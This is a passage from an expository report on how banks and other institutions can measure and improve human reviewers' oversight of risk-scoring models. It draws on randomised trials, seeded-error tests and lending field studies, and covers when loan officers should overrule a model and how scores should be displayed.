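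Suppose A's first decision was right on 45 of the 80 files where the model was wrong, and A kept that decision on 30 of them. A's relative self-reliance is 30/45, or 67 percent, which looks much better than an over-reliance rate of 62.5 percent. A switched from the right answer to the model's wrong one on 15 files, and warnings about automation bias might help with those. On the 35 files where A's first decision was wrong, A made the same mistake as the model independently, so more scepticism would help little unless A also had better information.

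A simpler measure is the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. It has the same weakness as the agreement rate, because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike.

The two-step procedure may also change the behavior it measures, because an officer who has already committed to an answer may treat the score differently from one who sees the score on opening the file. 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people, so the studies provide little evidence about how experts behave under either procedure.

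### Showing the output at random

A bank can measure how a score affects its decisions by randomly showing the score on some files and hiding it on others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. *Man and machine* (2026) describes the study as the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in judicial decisions. The software calculated a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge did not see it.

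The judge agreed with the recommendations 69.9 percent of the time when they were hidden and 75.5 percent when they were visible. Seeing them therefore added only about 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement was coincidence. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the recommendations alone tended to do worse than the judge.

Randomisation also gets round part of the selective labels problem. Suppose officers decide 1,000 applications without the score, refuse 300 and approve 60 borrowers who default. With the score, on another 1,000, they refuse 320 and approve 45 who default. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but random assignment means that both groups should contain about the same number of bad borrowers, *N*. The first group's refusals then include *N* − 60 bad borrowers and 300 − (*N* − 60) good ones.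 Adding the 60 defaults gives the total number of errors:

errors without the score = 60 + 300 − (*N* − 60) = 420 − *N*

errors with the score = 45 + 320 − (*N* − 45) = 410 − *N*

The score prevents about 10 errors per 1,000 applications, whatever *N* is. This estimate is valid only if the score affects borrowers solely through the officer's decision. It is an average for the whole system, so it cannot show which of A's refusals were mistakes.

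Officers also change as they get used to a score. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They divide the overall effect into an immediate effect, which occurs when people first see the output, and a habituation effect, which is the difference that earlier exposure makes. If a score would raise a newcomer's accuracy by 6 points but a regular user's by only 2, the immediate effect is +6 and the habituation effect is −4. The decline could be due to growing deference or growing indifference, and they suggest interviews to find out which. They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. A negative value means that using the tool has weakened users' own judgement.

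Showing the score on random files can misestimate its effect when habituation matters, because every officer sees it less often than in full use. Suppose a model is right 92 percent of the time and constant exposure makes officers 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is right. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 points of accuracy, so habituation adds 8.4 points in full use. Officers who see the score on half their files gain only 4.2 points, so the trial understates the benefit by 4.2 points. If officers instead learn to ignore the score after seeing it fail, the trial will overstate its usefulness. The Dane County trial also randomised by case. An earlier analysis found no sign that one case affected the next, but the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

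Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. Comparing the groups on any one date separates the effects. But in their simulations of growing automation bias, with the same 10-point rise in agreement, the design needed about 833 or more decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising by decision. A regional bank would do better to give the score permanently to a random half of its officers, which measures the overall effect without the bias. If officers might influence one another by discussing their files, the bank should randomise by branch instead.

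### Seeded cases

Another way to know which outputs are wrong is to plant the errors. A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed in a reviewer's normal workload. At an 8 percent error rate, a bank would have to determine the correct answer for 250 ordinary files to find 20 wrong recommendations, but it can seed 20 in an afternoon. The bank has to stop any decision based on a seeded case before it reaches a customer. Seeding may also help keep reviewers alert.

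A small test gives only an imprecise estimate of how many errors an officer catches. If an officer catches 8 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 22 to 61 percent, so a colleague who catches 12 may be no better. With 80 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 33 to 47 percent. A bank will therefore usually learn more by pooling results across officers than by ranking them.

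*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of four-point errors but only 29 percent of two-point errors, so the result of such a test depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. They also rarely revised their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI was wrong. A bank should therefore count final decisions as well as expressions of doubt.

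Precision in a seeded test doesn't carry over to normal work. If half of the test cases contained errors, reviewers with these rates would be right in 81 percent of their objections. On 1,000 files with 80 errors, they would object to about 35 wrong outputs and 92 correct ones, so they would be right in only 28 percent of their objections. A test full of errors may also make people more careful than usual. The AI model that acted as reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more as the stated error rate rose. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it is a reason to keep seeded errors about as rare as real ones.

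Testers also tend to plant the errors they can think of. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A bank that plants only wrong figures will not find out whether its officers notice a missing liability. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

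### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Occasionally a malfunction introduces the errors that researchers would otherwise have to plant. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied one at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The highest-risk calls also carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. A technical fault made the software read some of the records as zeros, which made some scores too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

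Staff used the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the highest-risk calls before its introduction and 71 percent afterwards. But they followed it less often when the score was wrong. They investigated 66 percent of calls with a mandatory flag, but 57 percent of those that carried the flag by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. Social workers who followed up these calls offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly spotted them only in the top band.

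These figures are not over-reliance rates, because the researchers compared the displayed score with the score the model should have given, not with the actual danger to the child. A call that narrowly missed the flag might still have deserved an investigation, and many of the errors were small. The recalculation also used records that had sometimes changed since the call, such as the suspected perpetrator's identity, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault. Still, the figures come from trained staff making real decisions about children, and nobody could ethically have shown them false scores on purpose.

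A bank could learn from its own scoring faults in the same way if it saved each score as the officer saw it. The Allegheny researchers could not recreate the faulty scores afterwards, so they had to use those the county had kept.

They suggest two reasons why staff did so well. All of the staff had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and they could still look up the family's history in the county's database, which had the correct values for the entries the software had read as zeros. The result is therefore encouraging for errors that a reviewer can check against a separate source. It is much weaker evidence of how well a loan officer would do if the only record of the applicant were the one that misled the model.

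## When a loan officer should be able to overrule the model

Before a bank designs its loan officers' screens and forms, it has to decide whether officers may overrule the model. It could let the model decide every application, let officers change anything, or allow only certain changes. Several lenders have tried these arrangements on real loans, and in some cases applications went to a person at random.

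### Car loans with and without underwriters

The best case for leaving people out of lending decisions comes from one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. In 2013 it introduced a system that could underwrite loans by itself, meaning it could decide whether to lend and on what terms. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the system or to a human underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about 2 million applications, which produced about 140,000 loans.

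The human underwriters' loans earned an average profit of 26.4 percent. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more and had a default rate 1.6 points lower. Their interest rates were also 0.44 points higher, so some of the extra profit probably came from charging borrowers more.

Incentives were one reason for the gap. The lender competed with others for loans from car dealers, and its rules required a special exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the deal could keep the loan just under that limit. Human underwriters were more likely to approve loans there, and gave them to riskier borrowers at lower rates. The machine's profit advantage grew to 7.5 points just below the limit, and its loans there were 8 points less likely to default within three years. Indarte (2021), who discussed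 the paper at a conference, noted that underwriters received an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on how their loans performed.

The other reason Jansen and colleagues give is that people struggle with complicated files. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. Indarte asked whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate, in which case incentives might explain part of the gap too. The answer matters because a bank can change how it pays its underwriters much more easily than how well they process information.

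The study's main limitation is that the human underwriters did not have the machine's recommendation, so they were not reviewing its output. The study also lacked data on rejected applicants, which would have allowed a fuller check of the random assignment. Indarte wondered whether an algorithm would do as well where soft information matters more, as in small-business lending.

### What officers miss in a borrower's file

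*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examined that kind of lending, using more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese company made between 2011 and 2015. The average loan was about 55,000 yuan ($8,000). Interest rates hardly varied, so the officers' main decision after accepting an applicant was how much to lend. They had no advice from an algorithm, but they had 70 recorded facts about each borrower and could phone the borrower, relatives or co-workers to learn more.

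Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment and tested it on the rest. In the test, Liu kept the loan sizes that officers had approved each month but reassigned the largest loans to the borrowers with the lowest predicted risk. For example, if officers had lent 90,000 yuan to the riskiest of three borrowers and 30,000 to the safest, Liu would swap those two amounts. No borrower could receive more than they had requested. Liu estimated that this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38 percent.

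The model found 147 variables that helped predict repayment, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also tended to weigh each fact separately and miss combinations, such as a level of education that matters more in one industry than in another. Alarming figures, such as a sharp fall in cash flow, were more common among borrowers who defaulted (28.1 percent had at least one) than among those who did not (15.8 percent), but officers reduced the loans of borrowers with such figures by too much.

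The same alarming figures prompted officers to find out more. Liu estimated the effect of soft information by training another model to imitate how each officer used the recorded facts. Any difference between the model's loan size and the officer's had to come from something else. That difference includes the effect of the officer's mood as well as anything learned on the phone, but it predicted which loans would be profitable. The officers combined the recorded facts poorly but were better at learning what the file left out. A figure like the bakery's fall in revenue might lead an officer to lend too little, or to call and learn about the burst pipe.

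The 38 percent is an estimate, because nobody lent the reshuffled amounts. It depends on an assumption about how a borrower's repayments would change with the size of the loan. It also measures only the gain from replacing the officers' decisions. A bank might gain more by combining the model with what officers learn.

### A slider for trade credit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested such a combination with suppliers that offer trade credit, which lets business customers pay after delivery. The 428 suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service that gives each customer a credit score and recommends a limit on how much the customer may owe. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers received an on-screen slider set at the recommended limit. The instructions invited them to move it to reflect their "expertise and private information".

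Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 percent more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not extend more credit overall. Their customers' payment records and credit scores then improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers.

The improvement came entirely from private companies that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other customers, the suppliers' adjustments made no detectable difference. This gives human judgement a narrower role than the usual claim that small private firms need a lender who knows them, because many of these firms now have enough public information for a model to use.

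When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also received more orders. Taking worse risks looks like an error if a model predicts only late payment, but a supplier might reasonably accept some late payments in return for more sales.

In *Technology is changing lending*, a commentary on the experiment, Sutherland (2021) points out that suppliers without a slider could also depart from the recommended limit, but with more trouble. Many suppliers had to attach the Credit2B report to each credit approval, and some needed a senior manager's consent to exceed its limit. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report itself. The result therefore shows the effect of making overrides easier and inviting people to use them, rather than the effect of allowing discretion at all. It covers only the first three months, and Costello sat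 on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Half-hour interviews at a Chinese lender

At a lending company in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to make the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so the model could no longer offset high risks by charging more, and the company wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

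The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer holds an online interview of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application, then decides and records the reasons, including anything new from the interview.

Officers often overruled the model, which had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans in the study. On average, they also set higher credit limits than the model recommended (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), charged lower rates (14.5 percent against 18.2) and lent for longer (25 months against 17).

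Chen and colleagues measured what the officer added to each loan as follows:

officer's contribution (%) = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the model's terms) ÷ amount borrowed

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933 on it. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowing rises in proportion to the limit, so on the model's terms the borrower would have drawn 50,000 and the company would have made 3,491. The officer's contribution is (5,933 − 3,491) ÷ 100,000, or 2.4 percent.

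All of that gain came from lending more. On the officer's terms the company earned 5.9 yuan for every 100 it lent, while on the model's terms it would have earned 7.0. This largely holds across the whole sample, where differences in the credit limit account for about 37 percent of the variation in officers' contributions and differences in the interest rate for only about 4 percent.

By this measure, officers raised the average profit on a loan from 12,109 to 13,153 yuan, about 9 percent, but they reduced the profit on 43 percent of the loans. The table shows how much more or less officers contributed on loans with a given feature than on other loans, in yuan per 100,000 borrowed.

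| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote long comments | 25% | +366 | +263 | +479 |
| Comments discuss business prospects | 14% | +215 | +22 | +466 |
| Comments mention family support | 13% | +460 | +204 | +787 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred borrower | 34% | +219 | +267 | +154 |
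| Officer and borrower from same province | 5% | −998 | −1,569 | −306 |
| Application prepared in a remote area | 13% | −596 | −884 | −203 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −700 | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer requested documents the model had processed | 18% | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Approved at busiest hours | 26% | −233 | −1 | −603 |
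| Approved around a holiday | 5% | −385 | −221 | −846 |

The top five rows list signs that the officer used soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help repay the loan. The bakery's burst pipe would count as an explanation of odd cash flow, a sign associated with a gain of 440 yuan per 100,000.

The next three rows concern incentives. An officer from the same province as a borrower might be better able to judge the borrower's character, but any such benefit was smaller than the apparent harm from favouritism. Officers are supposed to visit the employees who prepare applications, but they probably visit remote areas less often, which makes misleading applications from there harder to catch. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen, so officers who had fallen behind had a reason to approve more loans.

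The rows on loans elsewhere and requested documents are meant to capture algorithm aversion, but they are less convincing. Chen and colleagues argue that a model handles borrowers with several debts better than a person does, so an officer who changes the model's terms for such a borrower probably distrusts it. One officer did tell them that experienced staff "have better judgement than the model". But officers may have misjudged these borrowers, and a request for a bank statement may be the kind of checking that a bank wants.

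The last two rows are signs of fatigue. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018) found something similar at a large federal credit union, where using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy. An interview may give an officer useful facts, but the officer needs time and attention to weigh them.

### A change in how the company judged its officers

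Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating officers, and the number of loans they approved was an important target. From 1 July it gave equal weight to that number and to the default rate of the loans each officer had approved in the previous 12 months.

Comments about business prospects and family support were then associated with larger gains. The losses linked to shared origins and remote areas shrank and were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. However, officers who were behind their colleagues did even worse than before, perhaps because half of the evaluation still depended on volume. The losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to aversion and fatigue also grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who had to answer for the quality of their loans relied less on the model and found the decisions more tiring. If so, rewarding good loans may also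 encourage officers to override the model when they should follow it.

The company changed the policy for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. Around the same time, it separated the officers' department from the one that recruits borrowers, which could itself have reduced pressure to approve weak applications. The study also left out loans with some borrowing not yet due, which probably removed more long-term borrowing from the second half of the year than from the first.

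### Profits that nobody observed

Liu, who had carried out the earlier small-business study, discussed *The Value of Man in AI + Man* at a conference and objected that the profit on the model's terms had to be constructed, because the company never lent on those terms. The most troubling assumption is that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted under the model's terms.

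Suppose the model recommends lending 50,000 yuan and the officer lends 100,000. The borrower could have repaid the smaller loan but cannot repay the larger one, and the company loses 20,000. The calculation assumes that the smaller loan would also have failed, losing 10,000, so it attributes only the other 10,000 to the officer. If the smaller loan would have earned 3,500, the officer's decision cost the company 23,500. The calculation therefore understates the harm in the cases where discretion does the most damage.

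Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the defaulted loans, which they defined as those with a payment more than ten days late. Most of the pattern remained, but excluding the defaults also removed the cases that worried Liu.

Another, more informative check assumes that borrowers would have drawn the same amount whatever their limit, unless the model's limit was too low to allow it. Under that assumption, all three incentive problems still had a statistically significant effect, but only two of the five signs of soft information did, one of them weakly. The harm from poor incentives is therefore better established than the benefit of soft information. The sign that held up best was an explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow, with an effect of 184 yuan per 100,000, which is modestly encouraging for the bakery.

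Liu also objected that the study includes only approved loans. Because of privacy law, the company does not keep data on rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely refuse someone the model has approved, so the missing applicants are mostly people whom both would have refused. Liu wanted the company to count the exceptions, and suggested they would matter little below 5 percent but would warrant much more caution at 20 to 30 percent. If officers approve doubtful applicants only when the interview goes well, loans with favourable comments are a selected group, and the comments will look more valuable than they are.

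Banks elsewhere should also be wary of lending as generously as these officers. The company usually recovers at least the money it lent, because it presses borrowers' relatives and business contacts, sues if necessary, and operates in a country without personal bankruptcy. Lending too much therefore costs it less than it would cost a bank that loses most of the money when a borrower defaults.

### Reviewers with the same facts as the model

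The Chinese officers could draw on interviews, but many reviewers have only the information the model has already used. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) argue in *Second Opinions* that even these reviewers can add something. They used 2007–2020 data from LendingClub, an American platform where investors funded loans to individuals. An algorithm set the interest rates, and staff then verified some applications, including a group the platform selected at random.

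Borrowers whose applications had been verified by staff paid higher rates than other borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The staff's adjustments also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate. A higher rate can itself push a borrower into default, so Woo and colleagues used a disruption to the platform's funding in 2016 to separate that effect from the staff's ability to recognise risk. They concluded that the staff had mostly recognised risks that the algorithm had missed.

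The comparison depends on verification being random among borrowers with the same profile. Woo and colleagues believe that staff interpreted the same information differently, but verifying an application may also turn up new facts. They also acknowledge that some of the increases may have been precautionary, in which case some safe borrowers paid more because a cautious employee reviewed their file.

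Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, report a less favourable result from one of Germany's largest savings banks. They asked 27 bankers whether customers should invest in personal loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Each banker judged ten of 24 loans, both before and after seeing an AI's risk rating. The bankers had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, such as its size and the borrower's income, and they made the final decision.

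The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The experiment therefore doesn't show that giving bankers the final say made the recommendations less accurate, but it included too few bankers and loans to rule out a modest loss. Yang and colleagues also caution that the result depends on the 24 loans they chose.

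Their figures also allow a rough estimate of override precision. The bankers disagreed with the AI's recommendation on about 81 of 270 occasions, though they saw only its risk rating and may not always have known that they were disagreeing. When two yes-or-no recommendations differ, one of them is right, so a 3-point loss in accuracy means that the bankers were right about 36 times and wrong about 45. That is a precision of about 45 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

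The bankers' involvement did make customers more likely to follow the advice. On loans where the advice was the same, customers who learned that a banker had worked with the AI followed it 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for customers who believed it came from the AI alone. This helps customers when the advice is good, but it presumably also makes them more likely to follow bad advice.

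The German result fits older research on people working with AI. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining them tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. The systems in these experiments are now several generations old, and stronger models would, if anything, leave fewer decisions that people make better than the AI.

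### Which overrides to allow

A bank should allow an override when the officer can name a relevant fact that the model did not have. The burst pipe is such a fact, and a plumber's invoice could confirm it. A feeling that 9 percent looks too high is not enough, because it leaves the officer in much the same position as the German bankers. The bank can be stricter about overrides for borrowers with long public records, because the suppliers in Costello's experiment added nothing detectable for such customers.

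The fact an officer uses to overrule the model should also be hard to invent. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026) reports that borrowers who use ChatGPT to write their loan applications convey less soft information, probably because their applications are more alike. An eloquent letter about a burst pipe is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and a live interview or a call to the plumber is more useful.

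The model's gaps will change over time. Liu wrote in 2020 that it was difficult to train a computer to match people's adaptability in conversation. That is much less true of current language models, and a bank that records its interviews could give the transcripts to a model. If the score then reflected the burst pipe, the officer would need another reason to depart from it. The bank should therefore review its list of acceptable reasons whenever it gives the model new data.

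Officers also need an incentive to use their knowledge well. A bank can tie their pay to repayment over a long enough period and stop ranking them by approvals. When an officer knows the borrower, it can pass the application to a colleague. Few applications would have to move if such ties are as uncommon as in Zhejiang, where only 5 percent of loans involved an officer and borrower from the same province. The bank might also let officers decide whether to lend but leave the interest rate to the model, because a discount is an easy way to win a deal and rarely depends on anything the officer has learned. No study here tested that division, but the American underwriters' low rates just under the 125 percent line are a good reason to try it.

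Permission to overrule may not be enough if officers hesitate to use it. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when their instructions encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. This encouragement should suit officers who interview applicants better than those who only reread the model's data.

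A bank can test its own rule by letting the model alone decide a random share of applications and sending the rest to officers who see its recommendation. Among the studies here, LendingClub's random checks come closest to this, but they concerned loan pricing rather than approval. The bank would have to keep officers' pay and workload constant during the test, or it could mistake the effect of a new bonus for the value of their judgement.

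## What to show the reviewer

Once a bank has allowed its loan officers to overrule the model, it has to design the screen they see. For the bakery's application, the screen could show "refuse", "9 percent risk of default" or "high risk". It could also list the model's reasons, and it could give the officer a dozen facts about the bakery or seventy. These choices affect how often officers follow the model and whether they overrule it when they should.

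### A recommendation or a number

A bare recommendation is quick to read, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose the owner's account of the burst pipe halves the odds of default. A risk of 10 percent then falls to about 5 percent, and a risk of 40 percent falls to 25 percent. With the earlier break-even risk of 9.1 percent, the bank should now lend in the first case and still refuse in the second. An officer who sees only "refuse" on both files can't tell which decision the owner's account should change.

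A recommendation can also discourage disagreement. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default, such as a judge reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment. A mistake is worse for this person if it came from departing from the recommendation. A loan officer who fears no blame should refuse any loan whose risk of default is above the 9.1 percent break-even point. But if the screen recommends approval, and a wrong refusal would bring the officer blame equivalent to $10,000 on top of the $2,000 in lost profit, the officer will refuse only above 37.5 percent (12,000 ÷ (20,000 + 12,000)). The officer would then approve a loan with a 30 percent risk, but would have refused it if the screen had shown no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess find that a designer can do better by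 recommending an action only in clear cases and showing the score alone in uncertain ones.

Another option is to flag a file as important without recommending anything. INSEAD Knowledge describes a game in which such "attention signals" encouraged players to think harder, while "action signals" tended to replace their judgement. Players often made better decisions while they had action signals, but the article warns that a loan officer who has stopped reflecting may handle a similar case badly later.

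Showing people a score can also make them work harder. *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2012) studies a bank that randomly introduced credit scores to its small-business loan committees. Scores increased the committees' effort and output on difficult applications. Output also rose in committees that had no score yet but expected one later. Those committees had learned nothing new about the applicant, so a likely reason is that the score would let the bank check their work.

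A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. If 9 of 100 similar borrowers defaulted in the past, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 16 percent. If 900 of 10,000 did, the range is about 8.4 to 9.6 percent. An officer's knowledge of how local bakeries usually fare should therefore change the first estimate much more than the second. The loan experiments described below did not vary whether people saw such a range, so they don't show how officers would use it.

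### Why a coarser score can help

Someone who weighs evidence perfectly can only lose by seeing a coarser score, because it contains less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, show that this changes when people give the model the wrong weight. They describe the weight with an exponent, α:

odds after seeing the model = odds before × (strength of the model's evidence)^α

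Suppose the model's evidence should multiply the odds of repayment by 4. A person with an α of 1 does that. A person with an α of 0.5 multiplies the odds by only 2, which Dreyfuss and Hoong call automation neglect. A person with an α of 1.5 multiplies them by 8, which is automation bias.

Under a simpler lending rule, coarsening the score can correct the neglect. Suppose the bank should lend whenever the model's estimated chance of repayment is above 50 percent. The officer has no information beyond what the model uses, but still averages the model's estimate with their own. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the screen shows only whether the score is above or below 50, the officer will read "above" as 75 and "below" as 25.

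| Officer's own estimate | Model's estimate | Right decision | Officer sees exact score | Officer sees above or below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | Lend | 47.5%, refuses | 57.5%, lends |
| 70% | 40% | Refuse | 55%, lends | 47.5%, refuses |
| 20% | 95% | Lend | 57.5%, lends | 47.5%, refuses |

The coarse score corrects the first two decisions because the officer treats a marginal score as typical of its band. It makes the third wrong because the officer also treats a nearly certain score as typical. Coarsening the score helps only if files like the first two outnumber files like the third.

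The officer's decision can also depend on where the bank sets the threshold. If the bank moved it to 70, the first borrower would fall in the lower band, where the average score is 35. The officer would then lower their estimate to 37.5 percent and refuse a loan that the bank should make.

Dreyfuss and Hoong derive the best threshold from two effects of moving it. Files between the old and new thresholds switch from one message to the other. Each message also becomes stronger or weaker evidence ("above 70" is more persuasive than "above 50"), so a different set of officers will follow it. A designer can ignore this second effect if moving the threshold slightly hardly changes who follows the message, and if the files on which officers follow it resemble the rest. The best threshold is then roughly the score at which someone with no other information would be indifferent between lending and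 refusing. For the bank, that is the break-even point calculated earlier, a 90.9 percent chance of repayment. It would be 50 percent if a good loan gained as much as a bad one lost.

### The test with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the theory on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice decisions, each specialist judged 50 simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. They saw ten applications under each of five displays, in random order. They earned 10 cents for every correct decision, whether it was an approval or a refusal, so the theory's threshold was 50 percent. The model had all the facts the specialists had.

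| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and exact score | 69.8% |
| Application and "above" or "below" 30 | 68.8% |
| Application and "above" or "below" 50 | 73.8% |
| Application and "above" or "below" 70 | 66.6% |

Approving every application would have been right 66 percent of the time, and following the model 82 percent. Without the model's help, experienced specialists barely did better than approving everyone. Accuracy was two points higher with the exact score, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The coarse score with a threshold of 50 did 4 points better than the exact score, or 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between the loans, and saved about three seconds per application. Thresholds of 30 and 70 were just as simple to read but gave no such benefit, so simplicity alone can't explain the gain.

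The experiment found under-reliance. The specialists gave their own reading of the application too much weight, and the coarse score led them to follow the model more often. The theory also covers automation bias, but the experiment gives no evidence that bands reduce it. Telling officers that a borrower is above the break-even score is also very close to recommending the loan, and could make over-reliance worse among those who already trust the model too much.

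The specialists also had no interview to use. Dreyfuss and Hoong are running further experiments with reviewers who have private information, and the exact score may well be better for those reviewers. An officer who saw only "above" or "below" would not know that one call to the plumber could settle the decision on a file as close to break-even as the bakery's. The benefit may not carry over to other tasks either. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no advantage in coarsening when online participants checked facts.

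Letting officers pick their own display would be unwise. When offered a choice at the end, 69 specialists wanted the exact score, 45 a coarse one and 35 no AI. When asked for their ideal threshold, many named one above 50. The best display probably differs between people, since the coarse score raised accuracy over no AI by 9.5 points for men and 2.6 for women. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that assigning each specialist a threshold based on past decisions would add another 2.5 points, but they have not yet tested this.

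### More facts about the borrower

A reviewer can find a model's mistakes only with something to compare its output against. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, varied the amount of information in a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Some evaluators saw 12 common facts, such as income and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including tobacco purchases, online shopping, phone use and how often the applicant visited shopping malls or hospitals. The researchers also varied whether evaluators worked with the machine and whether they saw an explanation of its recommendation. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* gives these default rates:

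| Who decided | Facts available | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company's staff before AI | – | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone | About 70 | 10.6% |
| Machine alone | About 70 | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with explained machine advice | About 70 | 3.1% |

When evaluators had only 12 facts, machine advice with explanations lowered the default rate by about 2.5 points compared with evaluators alone. Evaluators improved on the machine's own results when they had both the explanations and the extra facts, but not when they had just one of the two.

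Lu and Zhang conclude that the combination made evaluators reconsider. When an explanation drew their attention to an unfamiliar fact, evaluators connected it with facts they had overlooked, which could correct the machine. For example, the machine relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men. Evaluators who saw this tended to reduce the resulting gap between men and women.

A lender can also reduce its default rate by refusing more people, so the 3.1 percent figure alone does not prove better judgement. Lu and Zhang also report more accurate predictions, which suggests that extra caution does not fully explain the result. A bank elsewhere may be unable or unwilling to collect some of these facts, but it could still give officers more of what it already holds, such as interview notes and supplier references.

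Evidence from radiology offers some support for spending effort on the case file. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists did not perform better on average when given AI predictions, but did when given contextual information that the AI lacked.

### Reasons that contradict each other

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, looked more closely at when people overrule a model. Evaluators of real loan applications first made their own decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final one. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. (ASU News introduces the study as a test of encouraging people to question AI, but Lu explains in the same article that the "encouragement" consisted of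 showing the reasons.)

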